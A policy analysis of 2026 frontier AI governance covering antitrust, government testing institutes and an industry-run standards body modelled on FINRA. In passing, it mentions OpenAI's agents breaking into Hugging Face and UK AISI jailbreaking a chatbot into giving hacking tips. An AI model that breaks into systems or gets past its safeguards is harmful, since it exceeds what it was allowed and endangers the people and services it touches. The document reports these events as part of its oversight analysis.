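Some people think antitrust law already prevents too much cooperation between developers. An article in Just Security argues that company lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at other developers, even about urgent security problems. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and a company that asks either agency for advice may wait months. If several developers agreed to limit a model's early release to trusted users, a court might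 treat this as an illegal agreement to restrict supply. The article's writers helped develop a bill on the subject, so they are not neutral. But Meserole's testimony that forum members had avoided discussing how to counter distillation supports their account.

Developers have reason to be careful. A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI of agreeing to slow AI development, according to *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). The filing doesn't prove that any such agreement existed.

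A U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies share information about severe AI risks and jointly delay a model's development or release. They would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay and prove in court that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety reasons. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to increase the risks overall.

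Critics doubt that developers need this protection. Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted clearer guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Guidance would be quicker to change than a statute, but it would not stop private lawsuits.

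A cartel of AI developers would also be hard to sustain. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does not want to take part in one, and a large developer that stayed out could take customers from those that slowed down. Smaller developers have more to fear from a narrow agreement that disadvantages open-weight models without slowing the large companies much. The bill expressly excludes boycotts and price-fixing from its protection for sharing information, but it has no matching sentence for joint delays. It would also keep companies' notices to the Justice Department secret, so a developer harmed by a joint delay might not know what the others had agreed. Publishing a short summary of each notice, without the security details, would let outsiders challenge an agreement that went further than safety required.

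## How far do government AI institutes depend on the companies they test?

Government institutes need a company's permission to test most advanced models before release, and they learn little about how the company trained those models. The institutes also hire staff and take technical advice from AI companies. But governments know things about weapons that companies don't, and in 2026 the White House restricted the American and British institutes more openly than any company did.

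### Access to unreleased models

A company can refuse to give CAISI or UK AISI an unreleased model. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release, but no law required them to. President Trump's June 2026 order kept testing voluntary. It also expressly disclaims any plan for mandatory licensing, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes.

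The terms of the current American arrangement are largely secret. In May, the Commerce Department removed its web description of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) came out in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later withheld key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long testers have with each model, or whether a company can object to what the testers publish. The National Security Agency (NSA) has a key role in the programme,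 but its deputy director did not name the participating companies, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

British testers can also lose access because of a decision in Washington. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays a senior official's explanation that this was US policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays a Telegraph report that the administration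 had reversed its request by mid-October. UK AISI could not legally require access to Mythos 5.1 in the meantime.

The EU AI Office has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model through its programming interface, or to its source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. But the Act exempts pre-release research, so the office probably could not insist on testing an unreleased model.

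These institutes don't need permission to test open-weight models. CAISI published evaluations of models from China's DeepSeek in 2025 and 2026, and a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) credits it with finding significant security vulnerabilities in them. American testers can therefore examine some Chinese models more freely than most leading American ones.

### Training, computing power and test methods

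Testing a finished model shows what it can do under particular conditions, but not necessarily what data the company used, what dangerous behaviour appeared in earlier versions or how the company tried to remove it. The Washington think tank IFP notes that competition leads companies to keep much of what they know about their models secret, and describes the briefings policymakers do get as infrequent, "high-level and sanitized".

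Computing power looks like a smaller problem, because testing a model takes far less of it than training one. IFP estimates that if CAISI were to do all its work, computing would add 8% to its staff and overhead costs, and contracts and grants would add 10%.

Companies also supply some of the tests. In October 2026, Scale, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with CAISI, which the government had by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem is meant to help agencies judge a model's chemistry risks. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025, so a frontier developer partly owns a company that is writing tests for the government. Meta's stake is not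 evidence that the benchmark is lenient. Government chemists could check by writing their own questions and comparing the results.

### Money and staff

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with a temporary loan | Roughly six to eight times CAISI's | Comes from the Commission's wider budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | About 100 or more | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work on AI |
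| Legal right to test unreleased models | No | No | Doubtful |
| Penalty for refusing access to a released model | None | None | Fine |
| Control over publication | White House | British government | Commission |

Estimates of CAISI's funding differ because ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) counts only the $10 million that Congress provides, while IFP and Transformer add half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Sources using either count put UK AISI's budget at around $80 million to $90 million. IFP thinks CAISI would need $26 million a year for a limited version of its work and $84 million for all of it. The president requested $27 million for the 2027 financial year.

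The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has recruited heavily from the companies it tests. According to the institute, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute also recruits from outside the industry. Its former interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

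CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led model alignment at OpenAI, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, later joined Anthropic. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as CAISI's director. Transformer reports that the administration's dislike of Anthropic was part of the reason. Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has been filling in.

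Researchers who used to work at AI companies know how developers test models and where the weak points are likely to be. Their ties to those companies could also lead to regulatory capture, but the individual cases don't show how common such ties are or whether they changed anyone's findings.

### Technical advice as a subsidy

Companies can influence an overstretched agency without misleading anyone. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff explained how this works for US legislators in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). Legislators care about more issues than they have time for. Lobbyists pick legislators who already share their goals and give them policy analysis, political intelligence and help with the work, so those legislators can get more done on the issue. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant because the legislators have to put in effort too. Their theory explains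 why lobbyists spend so much time with their allies, which would make little sense if lobbying were mainly about changing minds or buying votes.

Companies could shift an agency's work toward one subject by sending detailed material on it, even if everything they send is true. Suppose an official has 40 hours to write guidance on testing models and on independent audits, and writes one page an hour. Splitting the time equally produces 20 pages on each. If companies then send detailed material on testing, the official can write three pages an hour on that subject, and the same split produces 60 pages on testing and 20 on audits. If the official moves another ten hours to testing because the work goes faster there, the result is 90 pages on testing and ten on audits. The guidance on audits is now half as long, although nobody argued against audits.

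Technical advice from an industry body can be accurate but selective. A developer might send excellent evidence about how to test for biological misuse, but nothing about how often it cuts tests short to meet a launch date. To detect this kind of influence, researchers would have to check which subjects the advice leaves out as well as whether it is correct.

Hall and Deardorff's theory fits agencies less well than legislators, because lobbyists choose which legislators to help, while an agency running a public consultation invites everyone to comment. But an open consultation may still have a similar effect if companies can afford to send much more usable material than other groups.

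### How NIST revised its guidance on misuse

NIST's draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, lets readers compare what groups asked for with what officials changed. The first version, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), set seven voluntary objectives for developers, including anticipating misuse, preventing model theft, measuring risk and being open about it. It focused on a model's original developer and did not cover bias or discrimination.

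Even before the public consultation, the draft gave companies a lot of discretion. Under it, each developer was to decide what level of misuse risk was unacceptable, weighing the model's benefits in doing so. Industry could already reach officials through the institute's consortium, which the Frontier Model Forum joined as a founding member in February 2024, five months before the draft came out. But the consortium also included universities and civil-society groups, and there is no direct evidence that the forum asked for developers to set their own risk levels.

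In its comment of 9 September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum praised the draft, asked NIST to clarify its use of marginal risk and warned against publishing too much about safety tests. Other groups wanted different things:

- Jung (2024), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission from a technology policy think tank, pointed out that another federal agency had weighed the marginal risks and benefits of open models.
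- SIIA, a software trade association, wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where it could not yet give technical guidance, and to allow for differences between models.
- Chan and Anderljung, two researchers at the think tank GovAI writing in a personal capacity, asked NIST to define more clearly which models the guidance covered.
- Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a way to report incidents after a model's release and for attention to systems in which several AI agents interact.
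- MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from a research institute concerned with extreme risks, called for future guidance on accidents and on models that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

NIST published a second draft of its misuse-risk guidelines on 15 January 2025, after feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists five main changes. The draft described model evaluation methods in more detail and added appendices on cyber risk and on chemical and biological risk. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, gave advice better suited to open models, and covered companies other than the original developer.

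The emphasis on marginal risk is the change closest to the forum's request, but the idea was already in the first draft, and TechFreedom had raised it too. The forum probably helped NIST develop an idea that officials already favoured, as the subsidy theory would predict. NIST's list leaves out the forum's warning about disclosure. It also leaves out requests from groups outside the forum on incident reporting and unintended goals.

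Several groups said the new draft reflected their advice. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI, said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. IBM and Meta launched the alliance, so Meta belonged to at least two organisations that commented on the guidance. The Center for AI Policy wanted stronger safety rules, and its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) also welcomed several changes in line with its earlier feedback. Because groups with such different aims could all claim some success, it is hard to argue that a single industry body controlled the revision.

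### Where governments have the advantage

Companies depend on governments for some expertise. In its response on the AI Action Plan, the Frontier Model Forum said that the US government has "unique expertise and intelligence" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. NIST warned in the first draft of its guidance that information about such weapons may be closely guarded, and that developers may not have the experts to assess the risk. A company may know its model much better than an official does but not know whether the model's answers would remove a real obstacle to building a weapon.

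UK AISI also finds problems that companies missed. Its staff broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to provide hacking tips, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute shares its findings with companies, which try to fix the problems. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI. Companies chose what to include in those reports, but they had little reason to invent flaws in their products. UK AISI therefore produced useful, unflattering results even though it relied on voluntary access and employed people from the industry.

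The US government can also overrule companies. It placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed the release of GPT-5.6. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, July 2026) describes the administration dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

But Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on those decisions, even though the agency seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it offline. Senior officials and business leaders with access to the president mattered more. An agency with skilled staff and good access to models can still be ignored by decision-makers.

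In June 2026, the administration also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The president's order that month let the NSA's director decide when to share classified assessments of models' hacking abilities with developers and researchers. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because other researchers could build on its work. The halt seems to have been partial, since NIST's website has a notice about CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June.

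White House control has increased since then. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. CAISI's duties already include protecting American companies from what it considers burdensome foreign regulation, which gives it a reason to favour the industry even if it doesn't depend on any company for information.

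### Possible remedies

A legal right of access would stop a company from declining a test. The EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic offers some early evidence that legal powers help, because the AI Office could send formal requests when the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. It is too early to say whether the requests produced better information.

The main American proposal to strengthen CAISI would not give it a right of access. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill to establish CAISI in law. According to Transformer, the bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and make it harder for an administration to sideline, but would leave its work much the same. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million and had CAISI license outside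 auditors. Frontier developers would have had to use one of these auditors, but not to follow its recommendations.

Higher pay would probably help recruitment. IFP based its estimates on a salary of $195,200 for technical staff, close to the top of the ordinary US civil service scale, and said senior researchers would need more. UK AISI advertises most jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, plus a generous pension. It has still attracted leading researchers, one of whom chose it over a technology job in San Francisco, so interesting work and political support may matter too. Comparing the two institutes can't separate these effects, because UK AISI also has a much larger budget and a more stable place in government.

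Cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before joining a company they have dealt with, would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. They could also make it harder to hire researchers who expect to return to industry. Evidence from another field suggests the temptation isn't always strong. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues studied 336 lawyers at the US securities regulator and found that the prospect of a private-sector job generally went with tougher enforcement, perhaps because lawyers wanted to show their skills. There were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. A rule against AI testers evaluating a recent employer's models might remove the most obvious conflict with less harm to hiring.

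Governments could also pay outside experts, so that a small institute doesn't have to rely on companies for a second opinion. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, and says that safety claims now rest entirely on tests by companies or by assessors they select. That overstates the problem, since UK AISI and FAR.AI have both made public weaknesses that companies would not have wanted exposed. But most assessors still need a developer's consent to see an unreleased model, and an assessor who needs the developer's next contract has a reason to be lenient.

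IFP supports a bill to create a foundation through which industry and philanthropists could fund work at NIST, including CAISI's. The foundation would bring in money quickly, but it could also make CAISI financially dependent on the companies it tests. If Congress approves the foundation, it could prevent this by barring frontier developers from funding CAISI's evaluations, or by requiring the foundation to pool their contributions and let independent scientists decide how to spend them.

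## Would the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI be a regulator or a substitute for one?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write safety standards for frontier models themselves, and perhaps to run some of the tests that CAISI runs now. Press reports from September 2026 describe their Standards Authority for Frontier AI as a private body without government oversight. If so, it would not be a regulator, because no law would require developers to join it or follow its rules. Congress could later make it one. Until then, it might partly fill a gap in the law or give legislators a reason not to fill it.

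### How a public plan became a private one

The three companies' first proposals gave the government a much larger role. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO). Industry would fund FARO, which would write binding rules, but a government agency would supervise it and could veto its actions.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, drew much more attention to the idea on 14 July with an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable,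 frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. The rules could also cover foreign and open-weight models, but only if they reached a benchmark score set by the body. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown.

Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Kahn reported in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea and that OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". Even David Sacks, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted something stricter, a federal agency like the one that oversees aviation, with the power to block unsafe models.

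The administration was already working on a similar plan. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by Claims Journal, said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Anthropic and OpenAI had complained about how officials improvised restrictions on their models that summer, and financial companies wanted protection from AI-enabled hacking.

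Officials then drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models, according to two people who had seen it and spoke to The Information (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). The order had reportedly stalled by 28 August, when Hess (2026) wrote *US still pinning down AI approach*. One explanation, relayed by Stan, is that it lacked support inside the administration. The fullest public account of the later negotiations, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting (*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*), attributes the delay to opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both may be right, since executives can turn officials against a plan. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, reported that Zuckerberg had called President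 Trump about the proposed regulator.

According to 李's summary, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. The three companies had asked for a supervised body, and a competitor had lobbied against it. If the summary is right, they did not simply evade supervision, because officials told them to start without it. Even so, every developer, including those three, still had no federal regulator.

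Much of this history depends on people who would not give their names:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June | Google proposes a supervised regulatory organisation | Google's own paper |
| 14 July | Hassabis proposes a body like FINRA | His signed essay |
| 17 July | Bloomberg reports that the White House is reviewing a similar plan | Unnamed sources |
| August | A draft executive order circulates and stalls | Unnamed sources |
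| 13 September | The Information reports talks between the three companies | Unnamed sources |
| 15 September | OpenAI confirms that it is working with Anthropic and Google | Company statement |
| 24 September | The Information reports that the companies will go ahead without government oversight | Unnamed sources |
| 29 September | Companies make a separate pledge at the White House | Public event, but Zuckerberg's role in it comes from unnamed sources |

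The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed three days later that a joint project exists, but its name, launch date and lack of government oversight are less certain.

Within a single week, the public learned of two voluntary schemes, one from the three companies that had wanted a regulator and the other, the White House pledge, from Zuckerberg, who had reportedly helped to stop that regulator. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said he began thinking about the pledge at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign.

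The three companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they appear not to have announced an opening date, a chief executive or a list of members.

### What the authority would do

The reported plan gives the authority four main jobs. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn developers' existing voluntary commitments into specific practices, and certify independent auditors.

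Each of the authority's planned jobs matches a weakness in the current system, such as vague frameworks and the lack of standardised audits. A common definition of a reportable incident would also let outsiders compare developers if the authority published the reports, but the summaries of the plan do not mention publication. In its June paper, Google wanted auditors to send their final reports to the regulator in confidence, after companies had a chance to fix any problems. Confidential reports helped make the nuclear industry's inspections candid, but a public regulator backed those inspections.

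The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to supplement its work. More testers would be useful, particularly if they compared their results, but the arrangement would be harmful if a developer could skip a demanding government test by passing an easier private one.

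A private tester would also need the government's help, because much of what testers need to know about biological and nuclear weapons is classified. Google's June plan assumed that some of the regulator's staff would hold security clearances, and Hassabis wanted federal agencies and the national laboratories to take part in the relevant tests. A body entirely outside government could check whether a model writes working malware, but it would have more trouble judging whether an answer about a pathogen solves a problem that real weapons programmes have struggled with.

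The authority's coverage is uncertain too. According to 李, the working group did not expect Meta or many open-weight developers to be in the first round of assessments, though their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. The authority would choose the benchmarks that decide this, so its founders might be able to set the threshold to suit themselves. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Trump's June order directed agencies to develop a separate, classified process for deciding which models' hacking abilities make them "covered frontier models". A model could therefore be covered by one definition and not the other.

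Starting with only three companies would limit the authority's effect on the industry's minimum level of safety. FAR.AI's tests found weak safeguards at both Google and xAI, but the authority would at first cover Google and not xAI.

The working group has discussed possible leaders including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), another Chinese summary, reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Nobody had yet contacted some of the others. Choosing leaders from both parties might help the authority survive a change of government, but political experience would not equip them to judge whether a developer's tests were any good.

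Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano of CAISI, who also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well, but Christiano's board seat would probably stop him from counting as independent under FINRA's rules, which bar public governors from having a material business relationship with an industry member.

### How FINRA regulates brokers

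FINRA is a private non-profit, but the law gives it much of its power. Almost every American brokerage firm that deals with the public must belong to it, and members' fees fund its work. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers. It writes rules, licenses brokers, watches markets for manipulation and insider trading, and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

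*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains how the SEC supervises bodies like FINRA. The SEC must approve new rules and can add to, change or delete existing ones. Approved rules bind members with the force of law. FINRA's staff examine firms and bring cases against those that break the rules. A firm that loses can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, so the companies it regulates do not have a majority.

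Expulsion is FINRA's strongest penalty because an expelled firm generally can't stay in the business. FINRA can also fine firms. In 2021 it ordered Robinhood, a share-trading app, to pay about $70 million, including a $57 million fine, then its largest penalty.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | Standards Authority, on the September reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerage firms | Voluntary testing at first, then a condition of US deployment | Undecided, and no law requires it |
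| Approval of rules | SEC | Federal oversight, with details left open | No government role |
| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Unknown |
| Checks | Examinations by its own staff | Tests of each frontier model before release | Support for outside tests; its own testing undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Unknown |
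| Appeals | SEC, then federal court | Not described | Unknown |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry | Unknown |

The most important difference is that FINRA can end the business of a brokerage that refuses to comply, while a developer expelled from the Standards Authority could keep selling its models. Expulsion would hurt the developer only if customers, insurers or government buyers insisted on certified models. Thomas suggests that federal agencies could make compliance a condition of their contracts, which would give a private standard some force without a new law.

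Axios reported that Hassabis envisioned a board with an independent majority, but in his essay he promised only that the board would include independent experts. A board with two independent experts and ten company executives would fit that wording.

### FINRA's critics

FINRA has sometimes been lenient with the firms that fund it, even though the SEC oversees it. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring brokerages over investors, and that whistleblowers say it has done little about problem brokers at large financial companies. Kahn also cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to follow the rules.

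That complaint would be stronger in AI, where a developer can gain far more from a release than a broker gains from misconduct. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer gains $100 million by skipping a required test to release its model a month early, and that inspectors catch half of such violations. To deter the developer, the expected fine has to be larger than the gain, so the fine must exceed $100 million ÷ 0.5, or $200 million. FINRA's fine on Robinhood was less than a third of that. The power to stop a release would deter a developer much more reliably, because it would take away the gain.

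FINRA has also been slow to use its powers. It gained the right to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", as a warning to investors, but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but zero is still suspiciously low.

These failures don't prove that the SEC would have done better on its own. Thomas argues that a supervised self-regulator has advantages that Congress rarely gives an ordinary agency, such as the freedom to pay AI engineers around $1 million a year. Its members may also want it to be strict with their rivals, since a rule that is expensive for one developer may cost another very little. With only a few developers at the frontier, each would notice if a competitor escaped a test. But they could also agree to go easy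 on one another. Four members of the Frontier Model Forum loosened their promises to pause, and the forum did not publicly object.

Thomas also argues that an unsupervised self-regulator's best strategy is to write one acceptable set of rules and then stop. Thomas would let the government set a deadline for a new rule and write its own if the industry's version was inadequate, which would give companies a reason to keep their standards up to date. The Standards Authority would have no such supervisor, so its founders would have to update the rules out of concern for safety or reputation, or fear that Congress would act.

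### Who pays for the standards

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy support the general idea of a body like FINRA but think that whether the public can trust it will depend on its design. Nguyen and Duffy work at the Council on Foreign Relations and Tabassi at the Brookings Institution, both think tanks. Nguyen was previously the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi advised NIST on AI.

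They compare industry funding with the way credit-rating agencies worked before the 2008 financial crisis. The companies that issued bonds paid the agencies to rate them, so an agency that gave harsh ratings risked losing customers to a more generous one. Many securities with excellent ratings turned out to be very risky. AI auditors would have the same incentive to be lenient if developers could choose and pay them, even if the Standards Authority had certified every auditor. The authority could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund.

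An independent majority on the board would not fully solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members' interests gradually change and the board becomes less attentive to the public. They would instead use money from outside the industry to fund the definitions of "safe" and "tested", and have companies pay for shared testing tools. According to the September reports, the Standards Authority would do nearly the opposite, since three developers would create the body that defines the standards. It may still find neutral funding, but nobody has reported a plan for that.

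Thomas instead proposes funding the regulator through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI. No developer could then threaten to withdraw a large share of the budget, but only a law could impose such a levy.

Nguyen and colleagues raise several problems that FINRA never had to solve. An organisation with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Allied governments may not accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. People who worry about jobs or privacy may not trust a body that tests only for the dangers that companies and security agencies care about. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) criticises Google's proposal on similar grounds. The science is also unsettled. Models quickly outgrow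 benchmarks, and a certificate may be out of date as soon as a developer changes its product.

This last problem is some reason to start small. A private body can drop a useless test in a week, but a law that named the test might require it for years. Hassabis proposed replacing outdated benchmarks about every three months.

### Why not use the Frontier Model Forum?

All three companies had helped to found the forum, and they do not seem to have explained publicly why they needed another body.

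One likely reason is that the forum was not built to enforce anything, whereas 李 describes the new authority as a stronger mechanism that could participate directly in testing. Google's June paper treats the two as complementary, listing the forum's guidelines among the sources a regulator could use for its rules.

The forum's membership is another likely reason. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have only three of the six seats on its board, and Meta has one. If Zuckerberg opposed even a regulator run largely by industry, Meta was very unlikely to vote to give the forum inspectors. The three companies broadly agree, so they can move faster on their own than all six could together. The drawback is that Microsoft and Amazon may be outside the new body as well as Meta.

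A new organisation also has no record for critics to attack, and a well-known leader could give it a reputation before it has done anything. According to 李, a person who had worked with the forum told The Information that such bodies may not solve the problem, and that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating one. This suspicion is reasonable, because the forum's founders could have agreed to inspections and penalties at any time since 2023. Their decision to plan something stronger suggests that they too had come to think guidance was not enough.

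### A first step or a reason to wait

The companies have a good case for not waiting. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, Congress was busy with the November elections, and even the administration's friendliest plan for a regulator had stalled. According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), officials had met almost daily for months to discuss possible safeguards without settling the matter. If developers agree on incident reports and auditors' qualifications now, a future regulator will not have to invent them. State legislators made similar use of the companies' safety frameworks.

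A private standard can be better than nothing and still be much weaker than a law. Bill Gates's objection that self-regulation is not enough for AI is consistent with this, as is Nick Clegg's criticism of it at a conference in Amsterdam that September. OpenAI's own June proposal for a federal law asked for more than voluntary commitments. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, wrote in his response to Hassabis that he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones, along with independent audits.

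Hassabis's July proposal included the start of such a roadmap, because the tests would become compulsory once they worked. It did not specify who would decide that they worked, or by when. The September plan seems to lack even that start, since a body without government backing can't make its own tests compulsory. The companies could partly make up for this by publishing a date after which they would support a legal requirement, whether or not the tests were perfect.

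Thomas describes an intermediate step that would need no new law. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the government organise industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The developers could then write standards together with protection from antitrust lawsuits, one of their main legal worries. CAISI would approve the standards, which would restore a public check on the rules. But this would also give more power to a White House that has already restricted what CAISI can publish. A private authority might be more useful to the public if it published its findings and the government body could not.

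Whether the authority delays a law will depend partly on Congress. If Congress passes one of the three bills that were before it in early December, the authority's standards could save the new federal regulator a lot of work. Legislators might also decide that the industry is already handling the problem, as the forestalling model predicts. The three companies could make that less likely by backing a federal regulator when they launch the authority. If one of them instead cited its membership as a reason to vote against the bills, it would be using the authority as a substitute for a regulator.
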